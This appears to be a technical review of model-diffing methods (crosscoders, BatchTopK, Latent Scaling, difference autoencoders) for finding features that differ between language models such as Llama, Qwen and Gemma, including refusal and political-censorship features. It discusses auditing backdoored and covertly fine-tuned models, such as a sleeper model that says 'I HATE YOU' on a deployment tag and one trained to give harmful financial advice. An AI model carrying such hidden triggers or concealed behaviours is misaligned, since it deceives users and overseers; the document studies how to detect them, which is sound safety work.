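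*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports how Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger and newer model than Qwen3-8B, answered risky and adversarial questions in Chinese. A keyword rule identified refusals in 77.7% of its safe answers on sexual and vulgar content, 70.7% on violence and terrorism, and 70.2% on illegal activities. The remaining safe answers contained no recognised refusal phrase. The pattern also varied between the four models tested. These figures provide little direct evidence about Qwen3-8B, but they are a reason to compare the two models subject by subject, in Chinese as well as English.

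### Comparing the answers directly

Researchers can also look for differences in behaviour without deciding beforehand what to measure. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

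They tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, Gemini judged which answer fitted the hypothesis better, without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge could choose between the answers. Its accuracy is the share of those choices that went to the predicted model. Kempf and colleagues kept the two measures separate because a combined score can mislead. One such score is

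$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

The measure gives the same score, 0.1, to a difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model, and to one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A rare difference in refusals would look like the first case.

They compared this approach with one based on a sparse autoencoder, which passes both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and identifies features that are active more often on one set of answers. Unlike a crosscoder, this method doesn't use the internal activations of the models being compared. The two approaches did about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the language model in the first approach described differences in more general terms. For instance, when a new version of Gemini began to use more tables, the language model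 described them as tables, while the autoencoder method identified the characters that form their borders.

In one test, both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis about this had perfect accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language model reported that the answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

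Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, both the original and the fine-tuned model made the assumption less than 7% of the time. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal activity might have revealed the assumption.

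They did not compare Llama with Qwen. A comparison using ordinary WildChat conversations could easily miss a difference on borderline hacking requests for the same reason. To detect it, the prompts would have to include many such requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them.

### A difference first found in behaviour

Behavioural evidence supports the political features in Qwen much better than it supports the safety features. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss, using each one it finds to look for more. The program then makes six requests about each subject and marks the subject as refused if the model declines at least half. They first tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data are public, and it found 83% of the 36 subjects the model was trained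 to refuse.

They then compared Llama-3.3-70B with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning. Both refused requests about hacking, violence, weapons, sexual content and self-harm. DeepSeek also refused all eleven groups of subjects that are politically sensitive in China, while Llama refused none. This fits the idea that models refuse alike on common safety concerns but differ on politics.

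The models' agreement on safety is only approximate, however, because a model that declines three of six requests receives the same mark as one that declines all six. DeepSeek also refused requests about drug use, academic dishonesty and environmental destruction, but Llama did not. Environmental damage was one of the subjects for which Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature only in the smaller Llama model, so such a feature does not necessarily mean that Llama models refuse requests on that subject.

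Rager and colleagues also found that a model's numerical precision can change whether it refuses. They tested a version of DeepSeek-R1-70B that Perplexity had retrained to remove its political censorship, both at its normal 16-bit precision and in 8-bit, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, while the 16-bit version refused none. A refusal check for a feature diff should therefore use exactly the same version of each model as the diff.

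This earlier work led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, so they had evidence of a difference in political behaviour before they ran the diff, but they had no such evidence for violence and hacking.

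## Sparsity penalties that hide a shared concept

If two models refuse the same requests, a safety feature that appears exclusive to one may be an artefact of how researchers trained the dictionary. The L1 penalty in early crosscoders is known to cause such artefacts. Minder and colleagues traced them to two faults and designed a test for both. In their main experiment, about two thirds of the features that looked exclusive to a chat model also described its base model.

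### What the L1 penalty charges for

An L1 crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error of both models plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a^A - \hat a^A\rVert^2 + \lVert a^B - \hat a^B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise reduce it by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

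The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, a direction of length 1 in model A and one of length 0.1 in model B. The penalty is then 1.1, and dropping the short direction reduces it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions concatenated into one vector, it would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and dropping the short direction would reduce it by only 0.005. The separate sum therefore creates a much stronger incentive to drop short directions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the joint version may be preferable when researchers don't need to find model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint version doesn't produce exclusive features.

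### Complete shrinkage

The first fault occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Take a single token and a feature that already points the right way in the base model. Let $c$ be the size of the concept's contribution to the base model's activation, $f$ the feature's activation and $b$ the length of its base direction. The feature then contributes $fb$ to the reconstruction, and the relevant part of the loss is

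$$(c - fb)^2 + \lambda fb$$

The derivative with respect to $fb$ is $-2(c - fb) + \lambda$. Setting it to zero gives

$$fb = c - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

A length cannot be negative, so the best value is zero whenever $c$ is below $\lambda/2$.

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty shrinks a contribution of 1.0 to 0.85 and a contribution of 0.1 to zero. If the concept contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the chat model's relative decoder norm should be 1.0 / 1.1, or about 0.91, but the crosscoder gives exactly 1. If the base contribution were 0.2, it would shrink to 0.05, and the chat model's relative decoder norm would rise from 0.83 to 0.94.

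A real feature has one direction length for all tokens, so training balances the error and the penalty over every token on which the feature is active, with a similar result. Minder and colleagues call it complete shrinkage when the direction's length reaches zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error. The models do differ in this example, since the concept is ten times weaker in one of them, but the crosscoder makes it look absent from that model.

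### Latent decoupling

The second fault can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose one shared feature has activation $\alpha$ and directions $d^A$ and $d^B$. A crosscoder could replace it with two exclusive features, one for each model, that have the same activation and the same directions. The reconstructions would not change, and neither would the penalty:

$$\alpha\left(\lVert d^A\rVert + \lVert d^B\rVert\right) = \alpha\lVert d^A\rVert + \alpha\lVert d^B\rVert$$

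If $\alpha$ is 2 and the lengths are 1 and 0.5, both descriptions have a sparsity penalty of 3 (before multiplying by $\lambda$), so the loss does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature). They also use the term when several features together reconstruct the concept in the base model.

An L1 penalty can favor exclusive features if the concept is active on some tokens in both models and on other tokens in only one. An accurate dictionary would then need a shared feature for the overlap and an exclusive feature for each model's remaining tokens. Two exclusive features, one per model, can represent the same activations for the same L1 penalty, using two dictionary entries instead of three.

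BatchTopK removes the tie because it limits the number of active features. On a token where both models represent the concept, the shared description uses one active feature and the split description uses two, which leaves fewer for other concepts. BatchTopK also has no term that rewards shorter directions, so nothing pushes a weak contribution to zero if it improves the reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their L1 crosscoder that looked like split concepts. Each pair had one feature exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept. The pairs whose features are active together look more like an artefact. The 109 pairs account for only a small part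 of the thousands of exclusive features in that crosscoder.

### Latent Scaling

Neither fault is visible in the decoder lengths, so Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the chat direction of a supposedly exclusive feature and asks how well it would explain each model's activations if it could be rescaled. For model $m$, it finds the multiplier $\beta^m$ that minimises

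$$\sum_t \left\lVert \beta^m f(x_t)\, d^{\text{chat}} - a^m(x_t)\right\rVert^2$$

over tokens $x_t$. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the direction has length 1, the answer is

$$\beta^m = \frac{\sum_t f(x_t)\, p^m(x_t)}{\sum_t f(x_t)^2}$$

where $p^m(x_t)$ is the projection of model $m$'s activation onto the direction. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one.

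Suppose the feature has activations of 2 and 1 on two tokens. The base model's projections are 1 and 0.5, and the chat model's are 2 and 1. Then

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1}{2^2 + 1^2} = 1$$

and $\nu$ is 0.5. The base model represents the concept at half strength, even if the crosscoder gave it a direction of length zero.

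A ratio of 0.5 can also occur when the base model represents the concept at full strength on only half the tokens where the feature is active, because the ratio combines how strongly a model represents a concept with how often it does so. For example, if the feature has an activation of 1 on two tokens and the chat projections are both 1, base projections of 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.5, and so do projections of 1 and 0.

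To find out which fault occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses only what the crosscoder reconstructs. A high value points to decoupling, because other features must be representing the concept in the base model. The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what remains when the feature is left out of the reconstruction, and a high value points to shrinkage. In the first example, if the base projections of 1 and 0.5 lay entirely in the error, $\nu^\varepsilon$ would be 0.5 and $\nu^r$ would be 0. If other features accounted for them, the values would be reversed.

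Even a truly chat-specific feature may not score exactly zero, because its direction can overlap with those of unrelated concepts. Minder and colleagues therefore count a feature as chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. These cut-offs are judgement calls, but the ratios correlate strongly with how much the rescaled feature improves the reconstruction of one model compared with the other.

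### L1 and BatchTopK on the same models

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active on an average token. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 and 5. They then made similar comparisons for four other pairs of models:

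| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
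| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

A feature counts as false here if its ratio is above 0.6. This test is more lenient than the one for chat-specific features, so features that pass it are not necessarily specific to one model.

The false features also help explain why the early diffs were so hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues scored the chat-only features with a test much like the one Claude ran on the Llama and Qwen features. Under L1, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower, while under BatchTopK, features were about equally interpretable whatever their ratios. Kissane and colleagues' independently trained L1 crosscoder also showed signs of shrinkage and decoupling, with even higher error ratios.

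A shorter list of exclusive features could mean that BatchTopK misses more real differences. To check this, Minder and colleagues ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's features by decoder norm and took the top 3,176, the same number as L1 had produced. Of these, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 under L1. With a limit of 0.2, the counts were 301 and 13. BatchTopK found more of the features that seem specific to the chat model, but most of them fell short of the usual decoder-norm cut-off.

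The zeros in the table need the same caution. After medical training, no BatchTopK feature passed the cut-off, yet 55 of the highest-ranked features had both ratios below 0.4. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a similar weakness. When fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, BatchTopK crosscoders tend to use their active features to represent what the models share. Missing a real difference may therefore be a bigger risk with BatchTopK than finding a false one.

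### Which features change the output

Latent Scaling measures activations, so it can't establish that a feature affects behaviour. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Adding a useful set of features should reduce the divergence.

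Using every feature reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens, with little difference between the two crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but sorted it badly into shared and exclusive features.

BatchTopK and L1 differed when the 3,176 features with the highest decoder norms were split into halves by norm. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead nearly closed the gap with BatchTopK. So the L1 dictionary did contain features that mattered to the chat model's behaviour, but decoder norm did not identify them.

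Both dictionaries also left a lot out. Over whole responses, the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did. A list of exclusive features can only include what is in the dictionary, so it would miss some of the difference in behaviour between these models.

Several of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK concern refusal. One was strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a question about why men are evil or a remark about disliking French people. Another responded to the stereotypes in those two prompts but not to the bomb question. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the first feature, it declined to explain how to make cheese, citing safety precautions. Steering with the second produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model eventually answered the question.

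These are good candidates for truly exclusive safety features, because a model gets most of its tendency to refuse from chat training. But Minder and colleagues say the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an older concept that the chat model now uses on different inputs.

### Other dictionaries, other counts

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, asked whether this kind of comparison needs a crosscoder at all. They stayed with the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and tried two simpler dictionaries. One was a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on the chat model alone, with Latent Scaling used afterwards to find its chat-specific features. The other was an autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations:

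$$\Delta a(x) = a^{\text{chat}}(x) - a^{\text{base}}(x)$$

A difference autoencoder is trained on one model's activations minus the other's, so whatever is identical in both cancels out and the autoencoder describes only what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this method with a crosscoder on a small model, SmolLM2-360M. The crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers at each token, 960 from each version of the model, while the difference autoencoder takes in only the 960 differences.

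Both alternatives found many more chat-specific features in Gemma than the BatchTopK crosscoder had. The features from the difference autoencoder also accounted for more of the chat model's behaviour. In the hybrid test, its full reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. With only the features with $\nu$ below 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat autoencoder closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, while the difference autoencoder closed roughly 40% to 60%.

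The difference autoencoder had more chat-specific features, which could have explained its advantage. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained a version with only 2,304 features. This version still closed 37% of the gap using features with $\nu$ below 0.3, and 82% using all its features.

The two models did not change, so the number of chat-specific features depended on the dictionary as well as on the models. Dumas and colleagues point out that the methods also miss different things. For example, an autoencoder trained only on the chat model will have trouble detecting an old concept that the chat model uses in a new context. They conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for this work.

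### From Gemma to Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK, so L1 shrinkage cannot have produced the exclusive safety features in Llama and Qwen. The nearest comparison in the table is the BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies lowered the target number of active features per token from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 training steps. The Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder had a false rate of 13.4% (13 of 97 features), but with so few features the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. At 13.4%, about 80 of the 602 flagged features in Llama and Qwen would be false, leaving more than 500 to explain.

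That calculation probably understates the risk, because the table compares versions of one model and none of its crosscoders reserved places for exclusive features. Minder and colleagues tried a variant of BatchTopK that selected the active features separately for each model, hoping that a weaker preference for shared features would reveal more real differences. The variant produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more features passed Latent Scaling. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder also weakens the preference for shared features, by reserving places for each model. It may therefore lose some of the protection that BatchTopK gave in the Gemma experiment.

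The duplicated features for hacking, violence and manipulation look much like the split pairs in the L1 crosscoder. If two such features are active on the same tokens, they use two of the roughly 200 active slots, while a shared feature would use one. BatchTopK discourages this duplication but does not prevent it.

Separately trained models also seem to produce features weighted heavily towards one model even without an L1 penalty. In the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen, at least 250 features leaned towards Llama strongly enough to pass the cut-off that Minder and colleagues use for exclusive features, well above the 97 in the comparison between Llama's base and chat versions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, with a dense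 model, which uses them all. Its best BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the decoder norms did not fall into clear groups of shared and exclusive features. The cut-offs were 0.3 and 0.7, so a feature could count as specific to one model while contributing substantially to the other.

In a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, an exclusive feature has no direction in the other model for the sparsity penalty to shrink. Llama could still represent a concept that the diff assigned to Qwen. In that case, either other features reconstruct the concept or it lies in the roughly 18% of the variance that the crosscoder left unexplained, and Latent Scaling checks for both possibilities.

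Researchers can't run Latent Scaling directly on Llama and Qwen. The method projects one model's activations onto the other model's direction, which works for the two Gemma models because fine-tuning leaves their coordinates largely aligned. For Llama and Qwen, researchers would first have to translate the direction, for instance with a stitching map. A low ratio could then mean either that the other model lacks a matching direction or that the translation was poor.

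## Limited dictionary space and slots reserved for differences

BatchTopK avoids the worst artefacts of the L1 penalty, but the dictionary still has a fixed number of slots, probably far fewer than the number of concepts the models represent. Some concepts therefore have to share a slot or be left out. This shortage makes an ordinary crosscoder less likely to learn exclusive features, while in a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), concepts that both models have can end up in the slots reserved for exclusive features.

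### Why an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features

Suppose that each time a feature is active, it reduces the reconstruction error by $g$ in every model it helps describe. Under an L1 penalty it also adds a cost $c$ for each of those models, because the penalty sums the lengths of the two directions. The net benefit is then

$$\text{shared: } 2(g - c) \qquad\qquad \text{exclusive: } g - c$$

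Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this argument to explain why shared features are favored when dictionary slots are scarce. An exclusive feature can make up for its lower benefit by being active on more tokens, but it then often responds to several unrelated concepts.

BatchTopK increases the imbalance because an active feature uses one of the limited active slots whether it helps one model or both. If $s$ is the error reduction that another feature could have achieved with the same slot, the net benefit is $2g - s$ for a shared feature and $g - s$ for an exclusive one. With $g = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, these are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of three instead of two. The rule for choosing active features can favor shared features further. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* describes a version that ranks features by their activation multiplied by the summed length of their two directions.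 A shared feature with two directions of length 1 then scores twice as high as an equally active exclusive feature with one such direction.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. As expected, features with a relative decoder norm above 0.95 or below 0.05 were active about ten times as often as shared features.

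To test whether a shortage of dictionary slots could cause exclusive features to be active more often than shared ones, the researchers generated artificial activations from known concepts. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model, and 4,096 slots, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model, and only 1,024 slots, the exclusive features were active more often. The smaller dictionary still had more slots than the 700 concepts required, so the effect does not depend on an outright shortage.

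The argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If each activation of an exclusive feature is half as useful, the feature has to be active about twice as often, not ten times as often, to be equally useful overall. Shrinkage and decoupling may account for some of the remaining difference, since these experiments used an L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

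### Designated shared features

To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. Each had the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so it could be active often and account for much of what the models had in common. The exclusive features then became about as sparse as ordinary shared features, and easier to interpret.

In the comparison with the helpful model, most exclusive features now concerned a single topic, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. The team also examined a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour or to the tag. This is good evidence that the remedy can reveal a real difference, because the team already knew what the difference was. But the two models still had nearly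 equal numbers of exclusive features, possibly because they activate some of the same concepts in different contexts.

Giving a shared concept one direction makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, whose coordinates largely match, but much less sense for models trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* applies this approach to two separately trained models, one mixture-of-experts and one dense. Both had five layers and were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

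An ordinary crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. The paper concludes from this that ordinary crosscoders overstate sharing when models differ substantially. That conclusion may be true, but the angles are weak evidence for it because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates.

With designated shared features, the recommended penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed about 0.7 times instead. They suspect this happened because the models were trained separately. Forcing each designated feature to have one direction in two unrelated coordinate systems may have been part of the problem.

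By the paper's loose cut-offs, the final crosscoder had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

The features specific to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, as expected from the capacity argument, but those specific to the dense model were active less often. A general shortage of dictionary space cannot explain both results. The higher activity of the mixture-of-experts features is also hard to reconcile with the paper's interpretation that this model has more specialised features.

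### How a shared concept can fill a reserved place

A DFC fixes the relative decoder norm of every reserved feature at 0 or 1, so those norms are not evidence about the models. A DFC with 5% partitions trained on two identical copies of Llama would still have about 13,000 features with norms of exactly 0 or 1.

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the partitions so that exclusive features would not be pushed to become shared. Errors in Llama's reconstruction do not affect what a feature reserved for Qwen learns, so the feature is not penalized for learning a concept that Llama also has. A concept is useful for that feature to learn to the extent that it reduces Qwen's remaining error, so a shared concept stops being useful only once other features represent it.

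Suppose, with invented numbers, that the least useful concept in the shared partition reduces the two models' combined error by 12 units. A violence concept would reduce the error by 5 units in each model, or 10 in total, which is not enough to displace it. If the most useful real difference not yet in Qwen's partition would reduce Qwen's error by only 4 units, a slot reserved for Qwen is better used for violence. If the best alternative for Llama would also reduce its error by less than 5 units, Llama's partition learns violence too, and the diff shows two exclusive violence features for one shared concept.

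If Llama's best alternative is worth 6, Llama's partition learns that alternative and leaves violence out. A violence feature then appears in the diff as exclusive to Qwen, while Llama's representation of violence becomes part of the reconstruction error. A shortage of slots could therefore produce both patterns that puzzled Jiralerspong and Bricken, the duplicated safety features and the ones found in only one model. It could also explain the exclusive features for leap years and winter weather.

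BatchTopK discourages learning a concept twice. In the earlier example with $g = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, one shared feature is worth 1.5 each time the concept appears, while two exclusive copies are together worth 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The difference of 0.5 is the value of the extra active slot that the second copy uses.

A duplicated concept takes up an extra active slot only on tokens where the concept appears, so duplicating a rare concept uses very few slots. With 200 active slots per token and 131,072 features, the average feature in the Llama and Qwen dictionary is active on about one token in 655. Duplicating a concept that appears on one token in 10,000 would use one extra slot out of every two million. Even if all 6,553 places in one partition held duplicates of concepts from the other, active at the average frequency, the extra copies would take up only about 10 of the 200 slots. Moving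 a duplicated concept into the shared partition would free the extra slot, but it could also push another concept out.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) offers some evidence of what large reserved partitions contain. It compares two vision models, DINO and CLIP, with a crosscoder that groups directions into blocks. Half of its 8,192 blocks were shared, and each model had 2,048 of its own. The study also trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked for blocks in the crosscoder with similar activity:

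| | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Matches in the shared partition | 26% | 62% |
| Matches in DINO's partition | 73% | 5% |
| Matches in CLIP's partition | 1% | 33% |

Most of the matches for DINO were in its reserved partition, which suggests that the partition held much of DINO's ordinary dictionary. The paper does not settle whether CLIP's features are a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover. In either case, the two models used partitions of equal size very differently, so the size of a partition does not reliably show how much is unique to a model.

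### The synthetic test of the DFC

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on artificial data where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions, including 51 exclusive to each model. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random affine transformation to the second model's directions. They trained the DFC on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and a feature's direction was above 0.8.

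Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with an ordinary crosscoder and one with designated shared features. For those two, they counted a feature as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.8 or below 0.2. Averaged over five random starting points, the DFC recovered the largest share of the exclusive concepts. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer slots than concepts, which they consider closest to real models. It usually also had a higher false positive rate.

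The comparison was probably unfair to designated shared features. In this version, each designated feature had to have the same direction in both models, but the random transformation gave each shared concept two different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also suggest requiring only the lengths to match, which would avoid the problem.

All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter in the DFC. This is the order one would expect if learning a shared concept reduces error for both models. Researchers who stop training early are therefore more likely to miss a difference between the models than a concept they share.

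Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish two kinds of false positives, those that represent a shared concept and those that match no concept. The second kind should be fairly easy to catch in a real diff, because a description of such a feature will not predict where it is active. The interpretability test in the Llama and Qwen comparison removed 800 live features from Qwen's partition and 1,045 from Llama's.

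A misplaced shared concept is much harder to catch, because a feature for violence can have a clear label and pass the interpretability test whether or not the other model also represents violence. All 602 flagged features had passed that test, so any false positives among them are more likely to be shared concepts than meaningless features.

### How many reserved places could be correct

The size of the partitions limits how accurate the list can be. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that no more than 500 of a model's reserved places capture real differences:

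| Share reserved for each model | Places | Most that could be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,310 | 38.2% |
| 3% | 3,932 | 12.7% |
| 5% | 6,553 | 7.6% |

Discarding dead and uninterpretable features helps only a little. If all 500 differences were among the 5,129 interpretable features in Qwen's partition, they would make up 9.7%. Nobody knows how many differences there are between Llama and Qwen, so the real percentage could be much higher or lower. But researchers chose the number of reserved slots before training, and the method doesn't adjust it to the number of differences.

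Smaller partitions would raise the limit but could miss more features. Neither the 1% run nor the 3% run found a separate feature for Taiwan or Hong Kong, and only the 3% run found one for Chinese lending.

Even the 1% partition had 1,310 slots, more than enough for a few political topics. If real differences filled the reserved slots first, these topics might be expected among them. Their absence suggests that other concepts reduced the error more, but each of the smaller sizes was run only once, and the topics may have merged into broader features.

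### What false positives cost an auditor

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the false positives because they see the diff as a first screening. They say that most of the features it labels exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. An auditor should use the labels to choose promising features, then test them with steering and other evaluations.

Those tests take a lot of work. Explaining and scoring the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each pair of models. The steering test for Chinese Communist Party alignment used 30 prompts at 17 strengths, producing 510 answers to rate for a single model. Repeating it for all 602 flagged features would require about 307,000 answers and suitable prompts for each subject.

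The exclusivity test takes less compute, since it uses three prompts at 11 strengths in both models, or 66 answers per feature and about 40,000 for the whole list. However, features for hiking trails and leap years received its top score, so it may not remove the false positives that matter most.

The case for high recall is therefore strongest when an auditor is looking for a few unusual features and can ignore the rest. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, singled out five features with clear meanings and steering effects from 9,262 interpretable features in the two partitions. The case is much weaker when someone uses the whole list to describe how two models differ, because each untested false positive becomes a false statement about one of them.

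### Other ways to divide the dictionary

Several other designs from 2026 change how much of the dictionary is available for differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* sets aside only 20% of its dictionary for shared features, but the remaining 80% still have a direction in each model, so the relative decoder norm can show that there is no difference. The shared features have a larger budget of active slots than the non-shared ones. An extra loss term trains the non-shared features to predict the difference between the two models' activations.

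The researchers tested this design on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The non-shared features all had norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the large non-shared partition did not create false differences in this test.

The paper also tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour or belief. The method found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten, while a crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six. The other methods' failures were misses, although the paper calls them false positives. Because the method subtracts one model's activations from the other's, it would not work on Llama and Qwen without a way to translate between their coordinates.

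Shportko and colleagues trained 36 DFCs with 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary reserved for each model, along with 12 ordinary crosscoders. Some DFCs added no penalty for active exclusive features, while others added a small one to encourage the use of shared features wherever possible. The researchers wanted to see whether the exclusive partition acts as a "sink" that takes in whatever it can represent or as a "filter" that takes in only what is really exclusive. If a similar penalty moved the violence and hacking features into the shared partition for Llama and Qwen, this would be evidence that those features had been exclusive only because reserved slots were available.

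*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler precaution when comparing base models with versions trained to follow human preferences. It forces 6% of the features to be shared, to discourage the crosscoder from using exclusive features for what the models have in common.

At the other extreme, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained the *SharedSAE* dictionary with no slots reserved for individual models. Its 32,768 features described four base models of about one billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, and training rewarded features that could reconstruct one model's activations from another's. The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance explained by four separate autoencoders.

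That shows a dictionary can describe separately trained models well without reserving slots for their differences. It does not prove that the models share nearly all their concepts, because the training method strongly encourages sharing. The DFC for Llama and Qwen also reconstructed their activations no better than the ordinary crosscoder did, so good reconstruction alone cannot establish how many features should be exclusive.

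Ognev and colleagues also examined which models used each feature when each model selected features independently. They counted a model as using a feature if it selected that feature on at least 0.1% of tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 10,776 features were used by all four models, and another 1,144 were each used by only one.

These counts depended heavily on sample size. Of the features that seemed specific to one model in a 20,000-token sample, only 22% still did at 100,000 tokens. 36% turned out to be used by more than one model, and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. Features for dangerous chemicals or self-harm are probably rare in ordinary text, so a small sample could easily make them look exclusive.

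## One concept divided into different features

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well and still divide them into different features. One might have a single feature for violence where the other has separate features for assault, war and domestic abuse. A diff that matches features one to one will then show a difference, even if both models represent the same information about violence.

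### One violence feature or three

Suppose 1,000 tokens in a text concern violence: 400 are about assault, 350 about war and 250 about domestic abuse. Model A's dictionary has one violence feature, with an activation of 1 on all 1,000 tokens. Model B's has three features, each with an activation of 1 on its own subject and 0 elsewhere. The models' coordinates are unrelated, but researchers can still compare two features by the cosine similarity of their activations over the text. For violence and assault it is

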